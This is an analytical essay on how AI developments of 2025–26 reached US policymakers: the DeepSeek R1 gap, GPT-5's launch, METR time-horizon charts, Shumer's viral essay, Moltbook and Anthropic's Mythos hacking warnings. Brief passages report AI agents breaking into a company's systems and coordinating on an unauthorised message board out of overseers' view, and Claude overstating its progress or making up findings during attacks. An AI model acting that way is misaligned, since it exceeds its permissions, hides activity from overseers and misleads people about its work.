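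The pseudonymous writer scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the measured gap between Chinese and US models depends on whether one counts from the release of the next better model, from the release of the next worse one, or along a smooth trend. On Epoch's index, counting from o1 would put R1 only 34 days behind. But OpenAI had announced a stronger model, o3, a month before R1 came out, so its researchers were further ahead than its products.

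Schumer's "catching up" was therefore accurate. Epoch AI's data up to December 2025 show that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. R1 was about as close as China had come. The Sputnik comparison was less apt, because Sputnik was the first satellite, whereas R1 followed an American model of the same kind. CyberScoop pointed out that DeepSeek had also relied largely on American technology. *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People* (Rampell, 2025), an article by a partner at Andreessen's firm, stressed instead that Sputnik provoked the United States into decades of technical dominance.

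The most mistaken belief was that frontier models had become cheap. DeepSeek had cheaply matched the best public models of some months earlier, but building the next leading model remained expensive. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took over 16 times as much computation to train as R1, and xAI's Grok 4 took 125 times as much, though its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative. But extra computation didn't guarantee a better model. Grok 3 came out four weeks after R1 and probably used almost 90 times as much computation, yet scored about the same, although the version tested was not a reasoning model.

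Whether export controls had failed depends on their purpose. R1 showed that they could not keep a Chinese company from getting close to the frontier. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* argues that even the most effective hardware controls can't completely stop progress, because better algorithms make up for some of the missing chips. It also quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had "never been the problem", but that bans on advanced chips were. If DeepSeek saw the controls as its main obstacle, they were presumably having some effect, but nobody knows how good R1 would have been if the company could have bought any chip it wanted.

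Critics of the alarm can point out that American companies did not stop spending. Looking back a year later in *DeepSought*, Siegler (2026) calls the episode more of a hiccup than a Sputnik moment, though also something of a wake-up call. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, go further and say that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but R1 was much better at answering hard questions than at carrying out long tasks.

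The same article also supports the other side, describing two newer Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, as capable of many of the programming and agent tasks that have earned Anthropic most of its revenue. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 found that the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models had largely closed, to 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026). A small difference in scores can still represent months of work, but politicians who took R1 as a sign of lasting competition were right. This was partly luck, since an app's popularity and a misunderstood cost figure were poor evidence for that conclusion.

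Some errors also appeared in expert testimony to Congress. Later in 2025, the policy analyst Adam Thierer (2025) told a House hearing that within days Alibaba had released a model that "outperformed R1". He cited a Reuters article whose headline attributes the claim to Alibaba itself.

### The gap in late 2026

Raschka's figures allow a comparison of several open-weight models on the day their weights came out.

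| Open-weight model | Developer's country | Days behind the best public closed models at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | 175 |

By this measure, Llama had come closer to the frontier than R1 did, without causing any panic. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about half as far behind at its release on November 4, 2026, as R1 had been at its own. On December 3 it was still the best open-weight model, scoring 337 against 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Its lag had grown to 93 days, but only because 29 more days had passed. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

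Averages over longer periods give a somewhat larger gap. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) found in May that the best open-weight models had trailed by four months since January, up from three in an October 2025 analysis. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months on METR's time horizons, and finds that horizons double every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in less than a year. That is unlikely, because in METR's latest update the leading models' horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Mozilla, which promotes open-source software, adds that Washington debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

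These figures compare models that the public can use. As Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the gap between the laboratories could be larger or smaller.

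## The launch of GPT-5 and the belief that progress had slowed

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and many people took it as a sign that AI progress was slowing down. Less than seven months earlier, R1 had convinced many that AI was advancing faster than they had assumed. By the weekend after GPT-5's release, its mistakes were a running joke on social media, and the White House's AI adviser had announced that the predictions of runaway AI were wrong.

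### The launch

OpenAI had spent months raising expectations. In January, Altman wrote that he was "confident we know how to build AGI" and that AI agents would change what companies produced that year, according to IEEE Spectrum (2025). At the launch, he promised even free users of ChatGPT PhD-level intelligence, as Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) reported. The name raised expectations further, because GPT-4 had been a huge improvement on GPT-3 and people had waited almost two and a half years for GPT-5.

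GPT-5 is several models under one name. One answers quickly, others reason at length first, and software called a router sends each question to one of them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that on any given day only a small percentage of ChatGPT's paying users had been using reasoning models. The router should therefore have introduced hundreds of millions of people to an advance they had missed, but it broke for part of the first day, and questions that needed a reasoning model went to the quick one. Altman admitted the next day that the fault made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

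OpenAI had also withdrawn its older models without warning. Newport's *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* reports that more than 4,000 users signed a petition for the return of GPT-4o, which OpenAI soon restored. Many of the signers missed its personality, which has little to do with capability.

Meanwhile, users were posting GPT-5's wrong sums and mislabelled maps of the United States. Anyone can spot a wrong map at a glance, just as anyone can judge a generated video. GPT-5's main strength was programming, which, as Axios noted, didn't produce viral examples the way OpenAI's recent image generator had. Social media had spread AI's successes in the case of deepfakes, but GPT-5's failures were easier to share than its successes.

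Experts who looked at test scores were disappointed too. François Fleuret of Meta saw a "plateau", and Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry, wrote, "My work here is truly done." Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, published the day after the launch, says its writer had been too hasty in calling the release "surprisingly incremental". Press coverage was gloomier. In the Financial Times article *Is AI hitting a wall?*, Heikkilä, Bradshaw and colleagues (2025) quoted Stuart Russell, one of the first researchers to warn that AI could escape human control, who compared the moment to the start of the "AI winter" of the 1980s, when investors gave up on the technology.

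### David Sacks's post

On August 9, Sacks published a post of about 600 words on X, which Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reproduces in full. "The Doomer narratives were wrong," he wrote, using a mocking name for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. He said they had predicted a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and soon become a godlike superintelligence.

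Sacks argued that the opposite was happening. The leading models had similar scores, their makers kept overtaking one another, and each model was developing its own strengths, such as programming or mathematics. He described a "Goldilocks" situation in which five American companies were competing hard and open models offered 80–90% of the capability for 10–20% of the cost, so no single company was about to control everything. He also called predictions of mass job losses "as overhyped as AGI itself", because models couldn't set their own goals and people had to prompt them and check their work.

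Sacks did not claim that progress had stopped. He praised "strong improvement in quality, usability, and price/performance" and acknowledged that the race could change. His evidence, though, concerned how close the companies were to one another, and they could have stayed that close whether they were all advancing quickly or slowly. The absence of a take-off in 2025 also could not refute people who expected one later. According to Heikkilä and colleagues, many officials in the Biden administration had worried about the end of the decade.

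Sacks never named GPT-5, but he relied on "the latest releases" and wrote two days after it came out. Tyler Cowen, the economist who reproduced the post, made the connection to GPT-5 himself. He was pleased with the model but thought it counted against the more extreme scenarios, whether utopian or destructive.

Sacks had held most of these views for some time, and GPT-5 probably gave him a good occasion to argue for them. In June 2025, days after Anthropic's Dario Amodei had warned of 20% unemployment, Sacks told an Amazon conference in Washington that he didn't expect it, as Struyk reported for CNN. Bove (2026) describes him in January 2026 as still equating the doomers' position with giving up the AI race. He had left his job as AI czar by June 2026, when Ma (2026) reported his opposition to public stakes in AI companies.

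Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, went further, writing on X within weeks of the launch that the idea of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was "now effectively proven wrong". The word "now" suggests that recent events had at least strengthened his view.

### What the tests showed

METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, a record at the time. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. GPT-5's chance of success varied among tasks of similar length. According to METR, it always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

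Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* compares GPT-5 with its predecessors. The first two rows below use its figures, and the third uses an estimate for o3 from a forum thread by tdko. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Step | Months between releases | Change in 50% time horizon | Growth | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 34 | 9 seconds to 5 minutes | 33-fold | 6.7 |
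| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 29 | 5 minutes to 137 minutes | 27-fold | 6.1 |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 3.7 | 92 minutes to 137 minutes | 1.5-fold | 6.5 |

Obsolete concedes that the smaller jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 suggests a relative slowdown. But GPT-5 arrived after a gap five months shorter, so the horizon grew slightly faster per month. The estimates for the old models are too rough for the difference between doubling times of 6.1 and 6.7 months to mean much, but they show no sign of a stall.

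In August 2025 most critics were comparing GPT-5 with models only a few months old, and for that comparison the estimated rate of progress depends heavily on the numbers chosen. Using the 110 minutes that Kwa and colleagues give for o3 would make the doubling time in the last row nearly a year, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

People also had different expectations of GPT-5. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, called it "somewhat above-trend", and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) suggested that capabilities might have been advancing faster than the long-term trend. But if the time horizon had doubled every four months from o3's 92 minutes, GPT-5 would have reached almost three hours. GPT-5 could therefore set a record and be consistent with the trend since 2019, yet still disappoint people who had expected progress to accelerate.

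Other tests supported the sceptics more. Transformer reported that GPT-5 scored well below xAI's Grok 4 on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI, and about the same as o3 on several programming benchmarks. Sayash Kapoor's team at Princeton found that GPT-5 was cheap and fast but ranked near the middle of the models tested on tasks from scientific research to customer service. The version of GPT-5 that reasoned longest came first on two broad rankings, but CSET noted that it mostly led rival models by a few percentage points.

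*New Scientist* argued that GPT-5 had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. When Obsolete asked for examples, the reporter named two old benchmarks on which GPT-4 had already done well. On one of them, a programming test called HumanEval, GPT-3 solved none of the problems, GPT-4 solved 67% and GPT-5 solved 93.4%. The second gain looks small because GPT-5 could improve on GPT-4 by at most 33 points. GPT-4 failed about a third as many problems as GPT-3, and GPT-5 failed about a fifth as many as GPT-4. On SWE-bench Verified, a harder programming test, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 65%.

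The best evidence for caution came from METR itself. In a randomised trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks on their own projects when they could use AI tools from early 2025, although they believed the tools had sped them up. METR also ran an AI agent on a few of the same tasks and found that its code often passed the automatic tests but very rarely passed a human review. These results were a good reason to doubt how useful the models were at the time. METR had no earlier trial for comparison, however, so the results can't be used to judge whether the models were improving more slowly.

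### The argument that Washington drew the wrong lesson

Zvi Mowshowitz warned in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* that the launch could give decision makers in Washington "a very false impression" that progress had stalled. He thought people had overrated DeepSeek's R1 in January because of its pleasant free app and a misunderstood cost figure, and were now underrating GPT-5 because of its broken router and overambitious name. In his view, they also assumed that GPT-5 had cost far more to build than it had.

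Transformer's article *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* notes that Altman told Congress in 2023 that OpenAI released its models in stages to give people and institutions time to adjust to more capable AI. According to the article, this had mostly worked, because each impressive release updated policymakers' sense of the pace. But the approach depends on releases reflecting the underlying progress. The article suggests that OpenAI could have avoided the trouble by calling o3 GPT-5, which would have made the same progress look like a leap to the public.

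Both arguments rest on a claim about computing power. Rohan Pandey, who worked on GPT-5, said that OpenAI had used about 100 times more computing power in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for each new generation from GPT-2 to GPT-4, but not for GPT-5. If so, GPT-5 couldn't show that larger models had stopped getting better, because it wasn't much larger. Many readers would have assumed that it was. Heikkilä and colleagues cited estimates that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on hundreds of thousands of chips, against several thousand for GPT-4, which made GPT-5 sound like a huge investment that had failed.

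The sceptics can reasonably reply that if a model trained with 100 times the computing power would have been dramatically better, OpenAI had every reason to build it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist, saw "diminishing return" from models trained purely on text. Altman said OpenAI could have made another giant model but didn't have enough chips to serve everyone who would want it. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, denied any diminishing return from pretraining, but he had a strong incentive to do so because the company was raising money on its prospects.

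Even by Altman's account, making models larger had become an expensive way to improve a product used by 700 million people a week. The sceptics were probably right that larger models were bringing less improvement for the money, but they were wrong to treat size as the only source of progress. Much of the recent improvement had come from training models to reason, and a time horizon includes those gains.

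There is little evidence that people in Washington came to accept the pessimistic view of GPT-5. The most quoted evidence comes from Dave Kasten, an AI safety advocate, who wrote that "tons of people who barely use AI" had asked him what would happen now that GPT-5 was a failure. His account fits what the surveys and interviews suggest about how AI news reaches policymakers, but it is one person's impression, and Kasten disagreed with the people he described.

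The press also made the pessimism sound more widely shared than it was. The Financial Times quoted Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, as saying it made sense to focus more on applications than on "abstract ideas like AGI", but left out his next sentence, in which he warned that the technology was "still proceeding very rapidly". The newspaper restored the sentence after he complained on X, but by then many people had read the shorter version.

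Over most of the year, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus also pushed back their expected date for AGI from 2030 to 2033, according to *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping*, a sceptical forum post. A change over that long a period can't be attributed to the launch of GPT-5 alone.

### Chip exports and state laws

Heikkilä and colleagues wrote that suspicions of a slowdown were "already starting to feed into US trade and tech policy". Their main example was the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with export controls. They described Sacks's post and said Trump's deal with Nvidia came "soon after". Obsolete likewise places the decision to allow H20 sales after the post, but the dates don't support this.

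| 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | The administration bans sales of the H20 to China |
| July | It reverses the ban |
| July 23 | The White House's AI Action Plan proposes withholding federal money from states with burdensome AI laws |
| August 6 | Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, meets Trump |
| August 7 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| August 8 | The Commerce Department starts issuing H20 licences |
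| August 9 | Sacks publishes his post |
| August 10 | The press reports that Nvidia and AMD will pay the government 15% of their revenue from these sales |

Reuters' *US licenses Nvidia to export chips to China, official says* (2025) dates the reversal to the month before GPT-5's launch. The licences came two days after Huang met Trump, and that meeting explains their timing better than GPT-5's release in between. The 15% payment was new, but Fortune (2025) describes it as a condition for the licences, and White House technology staff reportedly hadn't vetted it. The payment therefore doesn't seem to have been based on a new assessment of AI progress.

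Trump did say after the launch that he might allow sales of a weakened version of Nvidia's stronger Blackwell chip. A belief that AGI was far off could have made such sales easier to accept, but this is a guess. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute told the Financial Times that the administration's eagerness to export American AI was "likely due to" its doubts about a sudden take-off. He was inferring a motive, and those doubts could easily have predated GPT-5. Mowshowitz rejected the idea that the launch changed policy ("Causation doesn't run backwards in time"), though he had the most to gain from showing that it did.

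The same objection applies to state AI laws. An attempt in Congress to suspend them had already failed when the Action Plan tried a different route, two weeks before GPT-5 came out. After the launch, officials who already wanted to override state laws could point to slow progress as a reason not to worry about the risks.

### How the verdict held up

The slowdown remained plausible for a few months. In November 2025, METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a version of GPT-5 for programming, at 2 hours 42 minutes, 18% above GPT-5's. The margin of error ran from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and METR called the result on-trend. In December, Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other worried researchers, began by saying it was "a weird time to be an AI doomer".

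Progress then sped up, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026. At the old rate of doubling every 207 days, the horizon would have grown from GPT-5's 137 minutes to about 11 hours by November 20, 2026, but METR's latest estimate is about 40 hours, or one work week. Part of the difference may come from the new set of tasks, but the August 2025 belief that progress was stalling was plainly wrong.

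Sacks's claims have held up better than the belief that progress had slowed. Several companies still compete at the frontier, and none is far ahead of the others. But his confidence that models wouldn't speed up their own development looks weaker now that Anthropic estimates that Claude leads about a quarter of the company's research and development. The argument about jobs isn't settled, since Amodei was warning about the next few years and Sacks dismissed the warning only in the summer of 2025.

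## Coding agents and the viral posts of early 2026

The long time horizons that disproved the supposed slowdown came largely from coding agents, which write, run and correct software by themselves. These agents improved quickly in the winter of 2025–26, but casual observers could see little of the improvement. Most people understand little of an agent's log, and the finished app looks like any other unless they know that a programmer would have needed a week to build it. Failures are also hard to see, because a program with a security hole looks the same as one without.

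Even so, a huge number of people learned about agents in January and February 2026 from an entrepreneur's essay about his own job, METR's time-horizon chart, and a website where agents appeared to talk to each other.

### Matt Shumer's essay

On February 10, Matt Shumer posted a 5,000-word essay on X called "Something Big Is Happening", written for friends and family outside the technology industry. Fortune published a shorter version the next day. That version, *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), compares the moment to February 2020, when few people took the coronavirus seriously. Shumer wrote that he was "no longer needed for the actual technical work" of his job. He would describe an app in plain English, leave for four hours, and return to find that the AI had written tens of thousands of lines of code, opened the app and tried out its buttons. He said the result was "usually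 perfect". He expected the same change in law, finance, medicine and other fields within about five years.

*"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole* reports that the essay had over 20 million views within 24 hours. QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026) puts the count at 73 million by the morning of February 12, but notes that X's figures aren't always reliable. The 73 million figure is well above the 47 million views reported for the Taylor Swift images two years earlier, although many of those viewers can't have read the essay, which takes about 20 minutes.

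Shumer stood to gain from the attention. He runs OthersideAI, which makes an AI writing assistant, and he invests in AI companies. In the essay, he tells readers to pay for Claude or ChatGPT, to follow him on X for advice on the best models, and to share the essay. A larger following helps his company, though the advice to subscribe doesn't obviously do so, since Claude and ChatGPT compete with its assistant.

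Gary Marcus, in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, called Shumer's essay "weaponized hype". He criticized it for giving no data on how often the AI made mistakes, and noted that others had failed to reproduce Shumer's claims about his own earlier model. He also cited the journalist Kelsey Piper, who had found Anthropic's coding agent sometimes perfect and sometimes maddening, as when it replaced her app's correct recordings of English sounds with subtly wrong generated ones. But Marcus conceded that something had changed in recent months and that users could leave the newest systems to work with less supervision. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that’s the only thing…*, also accepted that AI could complete long, complex tasks at record speed, but called the essay's tone and other conclusions irresponsible.

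METR's measurements help explain how Shumer and Marcus could describe the same models so differently. METR estimated a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two models Shumer recommended. The table combines that figure with the steepness calculated earlier for o3, so it is only a rough illustration.

| Chance of success | Length of task, in human working time |
|---|---|
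| 98% | 8 minutes |
| 95% | 23 minutes |
| 90% | 56 minutes |
| 80% | 2.4 hours |
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 10% | 154 hours |

Someone who gives the model two-hour jobs and doesn't mind redoing one in five could honestly call it "usually perfect", while someone who needs 98% reliability could trust it with only a few minutes' work. But most programmers would need at least a month to write tens of thousands of lines of code, and on this curve the model would rarely succeed at a task that long. Either Shumer's apps were much easier than METR's tasks, or he judged the results less strictly than METR did. He tested an app by using it, which wouldn't reveal a security hole.

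Shumer also wrote that if AI "even kind of works" at something today, it will almost certainly do it nearly perfectly in six months. The same curve suggests otherwise. Suppose a model succeeds at a task half the time. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the fastest rate METR has reported, they grow 3.2-fold in six months, and the chance of success rises to

$$\sigma(0.86 \times \ln 3.2) \approx 73\%$$

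Reaching 98% would take about two years.

Shumer's forecast for jobs is harder to judge. Coast FM reported in early 2026 that British and American employment figures showed little sign of an effect from AI, and that listings for software engineers on the job site Indeed were rising. In the same article, one of METR's researchers cautioned that such statistics lag by some months, while much of the progress in AI was more recent. Shumer relied on Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years, and most of that period is still to come.

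### Misreadings of METR's chart

The full essay supported Shumer's story with METR's chart, but Fortune cut that passage, so its readers got the anecdote without the main measurement. Shumer correctly reported that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take an expert nearly five hours, and that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every seven months, perhaps every four. As Marcus pointed out, he didn't mention that the five-hour figure was for a 50% success rate. Shumer then used the trend to predict that AI would work independently for days within a year.

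But the time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long a model can work alone. METR (2026) had stressed this in a January note on the chart's limitations, three weeks before the essay. A model might run all night and achieve nothing, or it might do five hours' worth of human work in twenty minutes, since models usually finish a task much faster than people do.

Shumer's extrapolation did, however, forecast the horizon itself well. From Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes in November 2025, a doubling every seven months would give about 16 hours a year later, and a doubling every four months would give about 39. METR's November 2026 estimate was about 40 hours.

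People had been reading too much into the chart since METR first posted it in March 2025. Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* described posts predicting that within a year AI would do a reasonable job on most messy intellectual tasks that take more than an hour. Time horizons easily passed one hour on METR's tasks, but those are mostly tidy pieces of software work, so the result was weak evidence about messy tasks. In March 2026, Thompson wrote in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood* that a metric which becomes a meme "gains in popularity what it loses in precision".

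METR's January note corrects several other misreadings. A horizon of five hours doesn't mean that people can hand over every shorter task, because some work is worth automating only at 98% reliability or better. Doubling the horizon also doesn't necessarily halve the human work that remains, because a model that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways, which take longer to fix.

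The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. If that ratio held for Opus 4.5, its horizon of nearly five hours would fall to three to seven minutes on such tasks. This is a serious problem for Shumer's argument that every job done on a screen would soon follow programming, since many office jobs consist of clicking through programs built for people.

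The chart's error bars were very wide by early 2026 because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the best models. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most in 2025. The tasks' topics were public, so a laboratory could improve its score by training on similar problems, even unintentionally. A commenter replied that six years of earlier results and similar trends in other data also supported the trend.

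| Model | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | Top of interval ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes | 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes | 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes | 11.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12.5 |

The 11-fold range of uncertainty for Opus 4.5 is about three and a half doublings, or about two years of progress at one doubling every seven months. The intervals for the two Claude models also overlap a great deal, so a post saying that the horizon had more than doubled in ten weeks could have been far off. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than the intervals suggest, because models tend to succeed and fail at the same tasks.

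The long-run trend is less uncertain, since the horizons on the chart range from seconds to hours. The METR note reaffirms the doubling time of six to seven months and an extrapolation in which AI reaches tasks of one working month (167 hours) in 2030. Even that now looks slow, because at the latest rate the horizon would grow from 40 hours to 167 by the summer of 2027. Ignoring the chart because its newest points were so uncertain would have been a larger mistake than taking those points literally.

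### Moltbook

Moltbook, which opened on January 28, 2026, looks like the discussion site Reddit, but AI agents write the posts and people are only supposed to watch. According to *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), the agents often wrote about their tasks, their owners ("my human") and the novelty of being observed. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called the site "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently, The Biggish reported. The agents' posts were much easier to share than a coding agent's log, because anyone could read an agent's musings about its own consciousness and take a screenshot.

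Within days, the security company Wiz showed that such screenshots proved very little. *Hacking Moltbook* describes how Wiz's researchers, browsing as ordinary visitors, found a key to the site's whole database within minutes. Moltbook advertised 1.5 million agents, but the database listed only 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. A simple program could register millions more, and people could post as if they were agents. In a blog post that Fortune (2026) quoted on February 2, Wiz's Gal Nagli concluded that the site was "largely humans operating fleets of bots".

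People could pose as agents, so researchers looked at the timing of posts for evidence of whether people had written the famous ones. An agent left to itself runs on a schedule and posts at fairly regular intervals, which become less regular when a person steps in. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) measured this regularity with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. It also examined what happened to each topic after the site shut down and restarted.

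Four of the six viral phenomena in the study, including the talk of AI consciousness, began with accounts that showed signs of human involvement. Moltbook's design had encouraged a fifth, and the evidence on the sixth was mixed. Timing is an indirect clue to human involvement, since a slow server can make an independent agent look irregular and a person can schedule posts to appear regularly. Regular timing also wouldn't show that an agent had chosen its subject. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, though some owners give their agents more freedom than others do.

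The agents also interacted much less than they seemed to. When one commented on another's post, the other almost never reciprocated. *The Moltbook Illusion* puts reciprocity at 23 times lower than in human social networks. *Mind Viruses* (2026) searched 1.4 million posts, up to March 18, for messages that agents might have copied from one another. About half of the posts belonged to a spam campaign for a digital token. Among the rest, one or a few accounts had written nearly all the copies of each message that at first seemed to have spread from agent to agent. The messages disappeared soon after those accounts stopped.

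Moltbook was therefore poor evidence that agents were forming a society, but its construction was better evidence of what they could do. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said he "didn't write a single line of code" and had AI produce the whole site. That supports Shumer's account of how little technical work remained for people like him. The site's unprotected database supports Marcus's warning about the security of AI-written code.

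In the July 2026 break-ins, OpenAI's agents cooperated out of public view, using a message board that nobody had authorised. Anyone who had concluded from Moltbook that agents couldn't cooperate without permission would also have been wrong.

### How each format misleads

A personal story, a chart and a spectacle can each publicise a capability that has little visual appeal, but they mislead people in different ways. Shumer's readers heard about his successes and couldn't know how many of his attempts had failed, or whether a lawyer would have the same experience. The chart counted failures as well as successes, but its single number for each model made rough estimates look exact and hid enormous differences between kinds of work. On Moltbook, people could see how the agents behaved but not the instructions the agents had been given.

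These problems call for different corrections. An aide who reads a story like Shumer's needs a success rate from many users. An aide who sees the chart needs to know the kind of task and the margin of error, both of which METR publishes. Moltbook was the hardest to check because the evidence was in a database and in the timing of thousands of posts, and the most detailed studies appeared after the excitement had passed.

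### What reached legislators

The clearest official reference to any of this is Senator Bernie Sanders's Senate floor speech of February 25, 2026. He cited METR and said that the length of tasks AI can complete was "doubling roughly every 7 months" (Congressional Record, 2026). He didn't mention that these were mostly software tasks or that the models failed half the time, so his listeners could easily have overestimated what AI could do. But the doubling time he gave was, if anything, too long for 2026.

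Sanders mentioned neither Shumer nor Moltbook. He quoted Amodei's description of AI as a "general labor substitute for humans", which resembles Shumer's "general substitute for cognitive work", but both phrases could have come from Amodei's writing. Sanders may also have heard METR's figure from the researchers he said he had recently met in California, rather than found it on social media. He cited the figure, along with the companies' spending, executives' predictions about jobs and the risk of losing control of AI, to argue for halting the construction of new data centres.

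No legislator or official appears to have cited Shumer's essay in public, though a reference would be easy to miss because searches for his name also return Senator Schumer. Axios' AI policy newsletter, *AI+ Government* (2026), didn't mention the essay on February 13, the day after the essay's view count reached 73 million. That issue covered Democratic candidates' AI platforms, political spending and a proposed tax credit for AI training. The essay did reach people who advise policymakers. On February 18, the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington policy group, published a video in which its experts discussed what Shumer got right and wrong and what the essay meant for American policy (SCSP, 2026). Some aides probably read the essay too, but public records wouldn't show that.

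It is unclear whether Moltbook influenced any legislator. The House of Lords discussed superintelligence on February 3, while the site was in the news, but the timing alone doesn't connect the discussion to Moltbook. The British government told members that its AI Security Institute had run more than 30 tests in the previous couple of months for dangers such as self-replication and deception, according to Hansard (2026).

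In April 2026 Senator Mark Warner described himself as "literally, hair on fire" about AI's effect on jobs and predicted 30% unemployment among recent graduates within two years, according to Semafor's *Sen. Warner says job disruptions from AI are a ‘hair on fire’ moment* (2026). He cited private conversations with chief executives, not a viral post, and said most of them played down in public the job losses they described to him.

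## Hacking ability and the agent break-ins of 2026

Warner heard about job losses in private conversations with chief executives, and many officials learned about AI's hacking ability the same way. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model that it considered too good at hacking to release, so ordinary users couldn't try it or post clips of it. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, and the public didn't learn they were responsible until OpenAI disclosed it ten days later. There was little to see in either event, but politicians responded to both within days.

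### Official attention before 2026

A few official bodies had followed AI's hacking ability for years. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, a British government team has tested models' hacking ability since 2023 and has had to keep building harder tests as the models improved.

Congress took up the subject after a real attack. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and that several of the attacks had succeeded. Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. Anthropic published a report on November 13, and 13 days later the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) asked Amodei by letter to testify. The three chairmen who signed it cited Anthropic's report and a Wall Street Journal article, and repeated Anthropic's caveat that Claude had sometimes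 overstated its progress or made up findings.

The International AI Safety Report, which scientists write for governments, changed its treatment of AI-enabled hacking at about the same time. In *5 Takes on Mythos*, foxphilip points out that the 2025 edition treated such hacking largely as a hypothetical risk, while the 2026 edition described real incidents. According to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy think tank IAPS, models had already shown sophisticated hacking skills throughout 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 brought a notable jump in February 2026. Shumer praised the same model that month for building apps.

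### Who heard about Mythos, and when

In late March, Anthropic accidentally exposed a draft blog post about its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Fortune obtained the draft, and on March 29 Axios' *AI's looming cyber nightmare* (2026) revealed that Anthropic had privately warned American officials about the model. On April 10, Fortune (2026), citing Axios, reported that Anthropic had given the warnings at least a month earlier.

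| Date in 2026 | Audience | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| By about March 10 | Senior federal officials | Private warnings from Anthropic |
| Late March | The press and the public | The leaked draft |
| About March 31 | Heads of large technology and security companies | A call with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent |
| April 7 | The public | Anthropic's announcement |
| April 7 | Heads of the largest American banks | A meeting with Bessent and Jerome Powell, chair of the Federal Reserve |
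| April 10 | News readers | Press reports of the call and the bank meeting |
| April 23 | Staff of the House Homeland Security Committee | Classified briefings by Anthropic and OpenAI |
| May 7–8 | Technology chiefs of federal agencies | Briefings by Anthropic |
| May 13 | Members of the House committee | A live demonstration by Anthropic |

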